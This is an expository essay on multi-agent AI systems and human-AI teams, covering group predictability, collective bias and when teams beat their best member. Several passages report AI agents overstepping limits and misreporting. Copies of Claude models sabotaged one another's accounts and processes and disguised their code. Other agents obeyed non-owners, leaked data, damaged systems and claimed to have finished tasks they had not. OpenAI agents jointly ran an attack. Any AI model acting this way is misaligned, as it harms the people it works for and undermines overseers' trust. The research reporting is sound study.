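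DeChurch and Zaccaro want researchers to look at a larger unit, the whole system, and do not conclude that each person should have a separate goal. They hypothesize that systems will do better when members are more committed to the system's goal than to their own team's, and they cite some evidence that points the same way. In one study, leaders who worked on the links between teams improved the wider system, while leaders who built effective teams did not.

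The National Research Council also found that coordination between teams predicts a system's performance better than coordination within them. But it reports that when the component teams did the planning themselves, they were more motivated yet took more risks and got in one another's way. It suggests leaving the planning to a team of leaders. On this evidence, someone has to pursue the goal of the whole system, but it can be harmful for everyone to do so.

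### What it means to share a goal with an AI

Research on teams of people and AI systems usually assumes a common goal. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 papers that report experiments on such teams. They found that 41 of the papers fell into five types:

| Type | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | An AI suggests what a picture shows and a person decides |
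| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | An AI navigates while one person flies the aircraft and another takes photographs |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | A person and an AI do different steps of the cooking in a video game, with the person in charge |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | A person and an AI play the same role in a football-like video game |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Several people and an AI answer quiz questions together |

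These teams differ so much that findings about one type may not apply to another. Hughes and Habli ask what it means to share a goal with an AI, and whether the shared goal belongs to the task or to the team, but they leave both questions open. The picture example shows why this distinction matters. If the AI's goal is to label pictures correctly, it can improve by getting more of the easy ones right, but the pair's decisions will be no better if the person already recognised those pictures.

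The studies also leave out the situations where individual goals could help most. The people and the AI never deliberately held opposing views, so nobody had to negotiate. No team had an outside manager, which Holmström's remedy requires, and none had members who simply added separate contributions to a total, as his four partners would. Hughes and Habli searched only for papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so they may have missed some. Still, success in these experiments is weak evidence about AI systems that work for rival owners.

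### Who answers for the result

Suppose the two original rescue robots belong to different firms, and a city tells them to find as many of the 16 survivors as they can together. Both go to A, and 6 people remain in B. The team has failed, but neither robot has broken an instruction that applied to it alone. If the city had ordered one robot to A and the other to B, it could tell from the record which firm's robot had disobeyed.

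Law and management assign duties to individuals partly for this reason. People with assigned duties know in advance what they must do, and others can see afterwards whose conduct to correct or punish. Assigned duties also protect people from blame for what others did. When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Hughes and Habli mention it along with "responsibility gaps", cases in which nobody seems responsible. They also raise the problem of overseeing a doctor and an AI medical device that work together but are regulated separately.

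But naming one person responsible does not guarantee that the work gets done. If one of the four partners kept the whole output and paid the others a fixed wage, that partner would work at 1 and the others would have no reason to work. The surplus would be 0.5, less than with equal shares. The responsible person needs some way to see what the others do, or some power over them. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) studies when declaring a single person responsible solves a free-rider problem.

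Defenders of team goals can answer that groups can be responsible too. List and Pettit hold that some groups can bear ethical responsibility for events, according to Champagne's (2012) review of their later book *Group Agency*. Courts already fine companies. A fine on the group can also prevent free riding, because it takes money out of the group, as Holmström's remedy does. If the four partners share their output equally but must also share a fine of 1.2 whenever output falls below 4, no partner gains by slacking. The drawback is that the three partners who worked hard pay as much as the one who didn't.

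Defenders can also derive individual duties from the team's goal, as the city would by sending one robot to each area, or calculate a separate reward for each agent from the team's result. Duties still have to cover coordination between agents, where large systems often fail. In the disaster responses and reconstruction efforts that DeChurch and Zaccaro cite, failures came more often from poor coordination between teams than within them. The city would have to assign someone to watch both robots' areas and change the orders if one robot broke down.

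## Whether agents behave in a group as they do alone

Language models are convenient for testing claims about wholes and parts. An experimenter can run one copy of a model alone and twenty in a group, then erase their memories and start again, which is impossible with people or embryos. Because each agent acts on a text prompt describing its situation, the experimenter can test it alone either with no history or with an invented report of what other agents have done. These two tests can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the group's behavior was predictable.

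### Choosing a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt includes its last five encounters but no information about a wider population, so the agent has no reason to seek agreement with anyone but its current partner. The researchers ran 20 to 40 groups for each of four models. Groups of every model came to agree on a single letter, within 15 rounds for three of the four models.

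Agreement by itself is not very surprising, because agents nearly always repeat a letter that has just worked and change one that has just failed. A simple mathematical model with no language in it follows much the same course. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued that the rule of keeping a successful letter makes agreement trivial, and that the models may have recognised the game from their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that if every pair stuck to its first success, different pairs would keep different letters and the group would never agree. When they asked the models about the game, each answered as if it were playing against one opponent. The reply makes it unlikely that the models were following a remembered script. Even if they had learned their habits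 from papers on this very game, it would still be an open question whether those habits predict what the group does.

It is harder to predict which letter wins. All ten are equally good, so each should win about equally often, but some won far more than others. To find out why, the researchers cut the list to two letters, Q and M. Over thousands of trials with empty memories, all four models chose between them about evenly, but groups of the same models still favoured one letter.

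The bias comes from how agents respond to their memories. For example, a Llama 3.1 agent that failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, returns to M 85 per cent of the time. An agent with the reverse history returns to Q only 45 per cent of the time. These rates would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. Averaged over the eight most likely memories, the chance of choosing M is 56 per cent by the third encounter. Agents then meet M more often, succeed with it more often and repeat it.

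Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that analysing isolated agents does not easily reveal this collective bias. They are right if the agent is tested with an empty memory. But the figures of 85 and 45 per cent also describe one agent's choices, so an experimenter could obtain them without a group, much as the engineer could roll a dummy robot towards area A and watch the real one turn to B.

### Predicting the group from one agent

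In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) gave a single model every possible memory of a two-word game and recorded how likely it was to choose each word. They then simulated groups by drawing choices from these probabilities, without running the model again. The simulated groups behaved very much like groups of real language-model agents. One agent's choice probabilities and the rules for who meets whom were therefore enough to predict the collective bias.

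This is practical only because the game is small. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have 1,365 possible memories, including empty and partly filled ones. With ten words, it can have more than ten billion.

Group size also affected the outcome of the simulations. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63 to 100 per cent as the groups grew. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more lean towards "gay". In small groups, early luck can lead the agents to settle on either word, but in large groups luck averages out and every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. The group size at which this happens ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

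For very large groups, Flint and colleagues could replace the simulation with an equation:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. The first term represents agents leaving state k, and the sums represent those arriving. The equation has the same form as von Bertalanffy's, with the products xᵢxⱼ representing the interactions. Medium-sized groups still have to be simulated many times, so they are the closest of these cases to Bedau's weak emergence.

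De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found an even more compact description of one agent. In their experiments, a randomly chosen agent learns which of two opinions, A or B, every other agent holds, and then states its own. It remembers nothing from earlier turns. Let m be the share holding A minus the share holding B, so that m runs from −1 to 1. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly all the agents' responses fitted one curve:

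P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

P is the chance that the agent chooses A, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning towards A. Two invented agents, both with β at 2, show what follows from the curve:

| Leaning h | Chooses A when the others are evenly split | Chooses A when all the others hold B | Share holding A in the end, if a large group starts at B |
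|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 3% | 3.5% |
| 0.4 | 83% | 8% | 99.6% |

Both agents prefer A, and both usually give way to a unanimous majority for B, though the second does so slightly less often. Once 8 per cent of the second agent's group hold A, the chance that the next agent chooses A rises to 15 per cent, then to 23, and the group loses its majority for B. In the first agent's group, the share holding A stops rising at about 3.5 per cent. When β is 2, the threshold between these two outcomes is a leaning of 0.27. Anyone with the whole curve can calculate this threshold, but nobody could guess it from the first column alone.

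De Marzo and colleagues tested the calculation on 20 pairs of opinions for each model, with ten runs that started with 95 per cent of the agents on the side the model leans against. The dividing line correctly separated the groups that stayed on that side from those that returned to the side the model leans towards. Temporary pressure can have a lasting effect. With the model Gemma 3, adding 35 agents who never changed their minds to a group of 50 moved the group from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification", and it stayed there after they left. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, 225 such agents shifted the group only while they were present.

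The researchers call a group "misaligned" if it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. The term does not imply that the group's opinion is harmful. They write that such collective phenomena cannot be predicted from individual behaviour alone. But their own theory predicts them from how one agent responds to others, so this is true only if "individual behaviour" excludes that response.

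### Groups of Claude agents

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes tests of its Claude models on several tasks larger than choosing between two words or two opinions. Some of the groups failed because each agent did what it would have done alone. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents managing job queues on a system with limited capacity each checked for an opening up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

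These agents make the same mistake as the two rescue robots that both went to area A. Anyone who knew one agent's habits and the system's capacity could have predicted the jam. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models, but still to act more alike than people would.

The outcome is harder to predict when the agents hold different information. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two job candidates, and divided the facts so that the ones they all shared favoured the wrong option. Suppose everyone knows the same three points in favour of Ann, and each person also knows a different point in favour of Ben. Each person therefore prefers Ann, although Ben leads by four points to three once they pool what they know. In 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's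 most capable models, chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, less than the 50 per cent expected if each group had chosen at random. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

So the solo test barely predicted the group's result. It measured whether an agent can weigh evidence, but the group also needed its members to share what only they knew and to take a lone dissenter seriously. Both are traits of individual agents, and researchers could test them with scripted companions. Anthropic did this for a related trait, trust. An agent had to choose routes from the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. When that rate was higher, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

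The most dramatic behaviour occurred when agents had incompatible instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the copies soon mistook one another's work for deliberate obstruction. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes and disguised their own code as a rival's. Anthropic ran 120 contests per model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, whereas most contests between copies of the older Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

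From the instructions alone, one could predict a conflict, since the program can run in only one of the three languages, but not sabotage or which models would stop. General ability wasn't a reliable predictor either, because Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. An engineer who watched each agent rewrite a program alone would have seen no hostility, because nothing would have gotten in the agent's way.

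Working together also changed what some agents could do. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects while sharing a forum. The agents built tools and specialised, and with the Mythos Preview model they found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. These totals overstate the group's advantage, because the group processed about four times as much text and made about half of its finds in code that the independent agents had no instructions to search. Within the same code, the cost per flaw was similar. But the group did not just do more of the same work, since only 12 flaws turned up in both searches.

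All of this evidence comes from one company testing its own models. Most of the experiments also lack a comparable test of agents working alone, so they are better evidence of what agents do in groups than of how much being in a group changes their behavior.

### Agents with email and a fortnight

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a looser study, in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with language-model agents that had email accounts, chat, files, lasting memories and the ability to run commands. The researchers were sometimes friendly and sometimes hostile. In the eleven resulting case studies, agents obeyed people who didn't own them, gave away sensitive information, damaged systems or reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another.

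Most of these failures need only one agent and one person. The spread of unsafe practices needs a second agent, so testing one agent without messages from others could not reveal it. The study is exploratory and shows that such spread is possible, not how often it happens. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test exchanged messages on a shared board and carried out an attack together, using exploits that other agents had posted.

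### Five simulated worlds

Emergence, a company that sells AI agents, made the bolder claim that well-behaved agents picked up bad habits from others. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents could talk, trade, vote on laws, steal, punch and burn buildings down. They could also die by running out of energy or by a vote. Every town had the same rules, which forbade theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth ran on a mixture of all four.

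| Model | Alive at the end | Rule-breaking in its own town, per 100 actions | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

(Three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived. The rates count only violence, theft and arson.)

The news site Verdict reported the company's statement that Claude agents had turned to intimidation and theft when they shared a town with other models' agents. The paper itself reports three offences in 8,168 actions, all by one of the two Claude agents. The Grok agents changed the most, breaking the rules about a tenth as often as they had among themselves. The mixed town had 237 offences in total, compared with the roughly 385 it would have had if every agent had offended at the rate of its own model's town.

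Deception was also against the rules, and counting it weakens the headline further. Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' statements against the town's accounts. In the all-Claude town, they confirmed 18 cases in which agents claimed to be poor while they still held credits, more than in any other town. They confirmed 12 deceptions in the mixed town, none by a Claude agent. So the Claude agents did break a rule when they lived only with each other, and on this measure they behaved better in the mixed town.

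The company hasn't said how many times it ran each town. The paper says only that each was run "several times", that the general pattern held and that the figures come from one representative run. It warns against treating the figures as causal claims. A single run with two Claude agents cannot establish that other models corrupted them. The Grok comparison rests on more offences, but the all-Grok town died out within four days, so part of the difference could come from comparing a short, desperate period with a longer one. The explanation is also unsettled, because the paper describes the majority in the mixed town as law-abiding when discussing Grok and as prone to violations when discussing Claude.

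If the drop in the Grok agents' rate is real, a model's record in its own town does not predict its record elsewhere. Nobody has yet measured how a Grok agent's chance of throwing a punch depends on what its neighbours do, although De Marzo and colleagues have made this kind of measurement for opinions. Without that measurement, we cannot say whether knowing the agents and the rules would have been enough to predict the drop.

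### Measuring what only the combination tells

Researchers who want to say that a group is more than its parts need some way to measure the difference. One comes from information theory, where a bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Suppose each rescue robot tosses a coin to choose between areas A and B, and you want to know whether they split up:

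| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Did they split up? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | no |
| A | B | yes |
| B | A | yes |
| B | B | no |

This pattern is an exclusive-or, because the answer is yes when exactly one robot is in A. If you learn only one robot's position, the chance that they split up is still one half, so you have gained 0 bits. If you learn both positions, you know the answer and have gained 1 bit. Synergy is information that several sources provide together but not separately. If the robots always travelled together, you could work out both positions from either one, and the information would be redundant.

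Partial information decomposition divides what two sources say about a target into four amounts: U₁ and U₂, which only one source provides, R, which either provides, and S, the synergy. Three of the quantities can be measured directly:

- source 1 alone gives U₁ + R
- source 2 alone gives U₂ + R
- both together give U₁ + U₂ + R + S

In the exclusive-or, the first two totals are zero, so S must be 1. But three measurements usually can't determine four unknowns, so researchers have to add a definition of redundancy. They have proposed several, and these can give different answers for the same data.

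Synergy is a precise version of von Bertalanffy's constitutive property. It does not depend on how hard the result is to derive, since anyone who knows both robots' positions and the rule can work out an exclusive-or immediately. Synergy depends on the parts' behavior as well as the rule. If robot 1 always goes to A, robot 2's position alone determines the answer, and the synergy disappears even though the rule is the same.

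### Ten agents guessing a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these measures to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent names a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses or the size of the group, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten name the same number, the total is a multiple of ten, so the group can't reach a target such as 254. It can reach 254 if, for example, four agents name 26 and six name 25.

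Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents had only the rules. In the second, they also had an invented personality, and in the third, they were also told to think about what the others might do. One of his measures is how well the group's current error predicts its next error, minus how well each agent's guess predicts it. A positive result means that the group's error carries information that the agents' guesses do not carry individually.

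Such a score can mislead, because it can be positive even when the agents don't interact. For example, two robots in separate buildings might each stay where they are nine days in ten and otherwise change rooms. Whether their positions match today gives about 0.32 bits of information about whether they will match tomorrow, while either robot's position alone gives none, so the score is positive. The score can also be negative when agents are perfectly coordinated. If ten agents move in lockstep and each one's move completely predicts the next result, the score is 1 − 10 = −9 bits, because the same bit of information is subtracted ten times.

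Riedl therefore compared his scores with those from shuffled data. One kind of shuffle shifts the agents' records in time relative to one another, which preserves each agent's habits but breaks any coordination. The two separated robots would score the same after this shift, so they would fail the test.

The language-model groups passed the test when their results were pooled, and chance alone would produce such a result far less than once in a billion times. Agents with personalities also differed more from one another in their behavior, and the differences were larger when the agents were also told to think about the others. The guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only when the agents had both personalities and this instruction. Riedl concludes that the right prompt can turn an aggregate of agents into an integrated collective. The pattern held for three of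 the four other models he tried, but not for the smallest.

Riedl's results also support a more cautious reading. Individually, only about 3.5 per cent of the groups had a score that would arise by chance less than one time in twenty, while chance alone should produce about 5 per cent. The pooled result can still be sound if many groups lean slightly in the same direction, but it doesn't show that any particular group is organised. In the condition that Riedl regards as most integrated, three agents predicted no more than the best pair among them, and he attributes the stability to agents aligning in pairs through the shared feedback. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions, but groups succeeded more often when synergy and redundancy were both high, though neither helped alone. All these results come from a single task, chosen because it rewards complementary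 guesses.

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Others use the gain over independent agents, or what a model without interaction between agents leaves unexplained. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that each of these measures captures part of the same decomposition, and that collective behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information. By that definition, the behaviour of two coin-tossing robots counts as emergent if the outcome measured is whether they split up. Bedau would not count it, since there is nothing to simulate. Riedl says that synergy can arise in very simple systems and is not a sign of sophisticated thought.

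Flint and colleagues' method would allow a more direct test of his groups. An experimenter could give one agent many invented sequences of "too high" and "too low", record how it changes its guess, and build simulated groups from the records. If the simulated groups showed the same synergy as the real ones, the organisation would be real, but it could have been predicted by studying a single agent closely enough.

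## Whether better members make a better team

The members' separate scores don't determine how well a team performs, so someone building a team can't rely on choosing and training the agents one at a time. This is true even if the agents never talk to one another. Suppose three agents answer questions by majority vote, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. The vote is right 78 per cent of the time if they make their mistakes independently, but only 70 per cent of the time, no better than one agent alone, if they all make the same mistakes.

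A team whose members are right 90, 60 and 60 per cent of the time, again with independent mistakes, still averages 70 per cent. Its vote is right 79 per cent of the time, which is well above the average member but below the best one. Psychologists call it weak synergy when a team beats its average member and strong synergy when it at least matches its best one, though information theorists use the word "synergy" differently. Weak synergy may be enough for a manager who has to use the whole team, but a manager who could give the job to the best member needs strong synergy to justify having a team, unless nobody knows who the best member is.

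### The dispute over collective intelligence

The best-known evidence that members' ability matters little comes from Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation in their scores. This factor's correlation with the members' average intelligence was only 0.15, which means that average intelligence accounted for about 2 per cent of the differences between groups. Its correlation with the intelligence of the most intelligent member was 0.19. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and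 worse if a few people did most of the talking.

Experiments like this may understate how much ability matters in an office, because the groups they compare have similar average ability. Psychologists usually scale intelligence tests so that about two thirds of people score within 15 points of the average. If researchers form groups of three at random, about two thirds of the groups will have an average within 9 points of the population's. An employer who picks only the strongest applicants can raise a group's average much further than that.

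Others dispute the result itself. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed the published data and found the case for a single factor weak. They argued that a few groups making little effort on every task could produce the same pattern. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, ran three new studies with 312 people and found that members' intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences in group ability. They found no benefit from taking turns to speak. Their statistical model allows for random error in the tests, which makes any real relationship look stronger. This may explain part of the gap between 2 per cent and 80 per cent, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

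The largest analysis supports Woolley's side. *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted that factor better than its members' skill did. Woolley co-wrote the paper, though, so it is not an independent check. All of this work concerns general intelligence and a group's general performance, so it doesn't imply that a team can do without people who have the specific skills its task requires, such as reading X-rays.

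How groups of people compare with their best member seems to depend on the task. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) summarises older research on problems that have a right answer. Groups can match or beat their best member if they can tell who the expert is and the person with the right answer can prove it to the others. For example, anyone can check a proposed solution to a code in which each letter stands for a digit. When members don't know who the expert is, they usually achieve only weak synergy.

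### A better AI and a worse pair

How well a person and an AI do together depends a lot on whether the person can tell when the AI is wrong. Suppose they have to name the building in each of 100 photographs, 80 taken during the day and 20 at night. The person alone gets 75 per cent of each kind right. An older AI gets every daytime photograph right and every night one wrong. A newer AI gets 90 per cent of each kind right.

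| | AI alone | Person takes over the night photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Older AI | 80 | 95 |
| Newer AI | 90 | 87 |

The person can anticipate the older AI's mistakes, and adds 15 correct answers by taking over at night. If the person keeps doing this after the upgrade, they replace 18 correct answers with 15. The pair's score falls from 95 to 87, even though the AI's own score has risen from 80 to 90. The person could raise the pair's score to 90 by no longer taking over, but can't bring it back to 95 because they have no way of knowing which ten answers are wrong.

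*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) found this effect in experiments. People worked repeatedly with an AI and learned when to trust it. An update that made the AI more accurate, but introduced mistakes where people had learned to rely on it, could lower their joint performance. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues proposed training the AI for the pair's result instead of its own accuracy. If the person will check the doubtful cases anyway, the AI can lose some accuracy there to gain more in the cases the person will accept without checking, and the pair may do better overall. The proposal assumed a simple, rational decision-maker, and real people are less predictable.

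*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzes 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. A user who wanted the best result would therefore, on average, have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

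The average combines very different results. When people were better than the AI at the task, adding the AI improved the results, but when the AI was better, adding a person made them worse. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when an AI gets it wrong. Combining people and AI also made results worse in tasks that involved making a decision. In tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, it improved results slightly on average, but the gain was too small to rule out chance.

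Most of these experiments predate AI agents that plan and act over many steps. Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025) analysed data from 667 people and found that skill at working with an AI is distinct from skill at solving the problems alone. People who were better at seeing things from another's point of view did better with the AI but not by themselves. So even when choosing the human member of a team, relying on a solo test may lead to the wrong choice.

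Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, expect agents' errors to be harder to anticipate. An agent can change its plan midway, explain a weak answer fluently, and behave differently after an update or as its memory grows. In the example with the photographs, the person would have to keep relearning the AI's weak points. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how much harm such changes do.

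### Language models and their best member

Pappu and colleagues also ran their own experiments, with teams of four different language models. The models answered each question separately, discussed it for four rounds and then voted. The researchers used 100 questions from each of five standard tests. The figures below are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Vote without discussion | Team after discussion | Best single model | Team that knows the expert | At least one member right |
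|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 83 | 86 | 86.5 | 86 | 91.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 73 | 76 | 78 | 83 | 88.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 44 | 51 | 52 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Very hard questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 14 | 28 | 29 | 36 | 47.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 61 | 63 | 73.5 | 75 | 79 |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short of their best member by 6.3 to 41.1 per cent. These figures exaggerate the problem because the "best member" changes from question to question. The last column gives this benchmark, the score of someone who always knew which model to ask. Against the best single model, the teams were at most two points behind on four of the tests, which could easily be chance with 100 questions. The shortfall was large only in mathematics. Discussion also did better than a simple vote on every test. These teams resemble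 the one with members at 90, 60 and 60, where a vote lets the weaker members outnumber the strongest and discussion recovers some of the loss.

When the researchers told a team which member was the expert on each question, the team beat the best single model on four of the five tests. No team in real use would have this help, since the researchers chose the expert by checking the models' answers. But the result complicates the paper's explanation that teams have more trouble using expertise than finding it. On the science, factual and mathematics tests, naming the expert closed more than half of the gap to the last column, so on those tests, at least, finding the expert was the larger part of the problem.

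The explanation fits a different set of experiments better. In one, four agents had to rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon. One agent, the expert, had NASA's reasons for the correct ranking. The team's error was 79 per cent larger than the expert's when the others didn't know who the expert was, and 82 per cent larger when they did. In one discussion, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list, pointing out that spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent called this a valid point, then suggested eighth place as a compromise.

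Teams that compromised more fell further behind their expert, and the gap widened as teams grew from two agents to eight. But compromise also meant that an agent told to sabotage the ranking did little damage. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful makes them too agreeable, but they haven't tested this. They also say that people, unlike the models, defer to a known expert, but that comparison relies on earlier studies of human groups. The Moon experiment used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, so it is weak evidence about the most capable ones.

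*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes related failures among agents that estimate the probability of events. In one case, criticism from the other agents eliminated a correct minority view. In another, the agents worked in a chain, and later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found real evidence. In a third, agents meant to reach a consensus were drawn to the midpoint. Each is a single case, but in each the fault lies in how the agents combined their opinions.

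### Which tasks gain from a team

The widest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with teams of agents running on the same model, so a team that beats the single agent also beats its best member. They tried nine models, six kinds of task and four ways of organising a team, and aimed to give the single agent and the teams the same computing budget. In the first design, agents worked independently and a program joined their answers without checking them. In the second, agents debated as peers. The third put workers under a coordinator, and the fourth, a hybrid, also let those workers talk to each other.

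Averaged over the models, the percentages of tasks completed were:

| Task | One agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Searching the web | 32 | 35 | 21 |
| Office work with many software tools | 63 | 66 | 56 |
| Running commands on a computer | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Fixing faults in software | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57 | 35 | 17 |

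In financial analysis, one agent can read a company's official filings while another follows the news and a third examines its operations, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. A single agent has to do these tasks in turn and tends not to get far enough with any of them. Making an object in Minecraft may take only three steps: look up the recipe, put the materials in place and craft the object. The teams split even this into separate jobs, with one agent researching the recipe and another checking an inventory that all of them could already see.

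When the total number of steps is limited, handovers can keep a team from finishing a task that one agent could complete. Suppose a task takes 12 steps in strict order and the limit is 15. One agent finishes with three steps to spare. Three agents with five steps each have to hand the work over at least twice, and if each handover takes two steps, they need at least 16 and run out. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) cites other studies in which teams tend to do better on work that divides into parallel parts and can do worse on work whose steps depend closely on one another. Whether a team helps therefore depends partly on the near-decomposability of the task.

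Using a team led to an average loss of 0.3 per cent across all the tasks and team designs. This average is not much use to anyone with a particular task, because the results ranged from a gain of 81 per cent to a loss of 70 per cent.

Larger teams have their own problems. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks for a similar effect among agents that build web applications, and finds that each agent processes the least text when the team has about eight agents. This doesn't show that eight is the best size, because the team's total can still rise and the measure leaves out whether the application works. For example, if four agents processed 200 pages each and eight processed 150 each, the total would rise from 800 pages to 1,200.

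How a designer connects the agents can matter a good deal, even when the model stays the same. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,600 records of runs from seven systems, which failed on between 41 and 87 per cent of their tasks. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. By changing a system's design but not its model, they raised its success by up to 15.6 per cent. The failure rates don't show that working in a team caused the failures, since a single agent might have failed at the same tasks.

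Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models on the web searches. Three copies of GPT-5 that debated as peers completed 50 per cent of the tasks. The team completed 56 per cent when the much weaker GPT-5-nano replaced one of them, and 51 per cent when it replaced two. These differences are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the weaker members did harm. Weaker members did lower the results of teams with a coordinator. An all-GPT-5 team with a coordinator completed 34 per cent of the tasks, but this fell to 19 per cent when GPT-5-nano did the searching and 21 per cent when GPT-5-nano was the coordinator. How much a better member helps therefore depends on how the team is organised and which job that member has.

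### Predicting the team's score

Better models usually made better teams. In Kim and colleagues' data, average performance rose with a model's score on general tests under every way of organising the agents. Solo scores are a reasonable guide to which of two models to build a team from, but a much poorer guide to whether to build a team at all.

Kim and colleagues tried to predict both from measurable quantities. They fitted an equation to all 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using 19 quantities such as the model's general ability, the number of software tools, the single agent's score and the amount of communication. On combinations they had held back, the equation accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in success. A version with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounted for 36 per cent, so the detailed measurements of how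 the agents interacted added almost nothing to the prediction of the score itself.

The full equation was better at ranking the options. It picked the best organisation for 87 per cent of the held-back combinations, compared with 54 per cent for a rule based on the model's ability alone. But these combinations came from the same six kinds of task used to fit it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that predicting success rates on an unfamiliar kind of task is much harder.

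Their most quoted rule is that teams stop helping once a single agent completes more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. This is plausible because an agent that rarely fails leaves its teammates little to correct, and some results fit the rule well. Of the 20 software faults, GPT-5-nano fixed 1 alone and up to 7 in a team, while Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 14 alone and at most 11 in a team. The rule was right in 15 of 16 such comparisons. However, each comparison uses one solo score and the best of four team scores, all from the same 20 tasks, so a model that was unlucky alone will look as if it gained from teammates.

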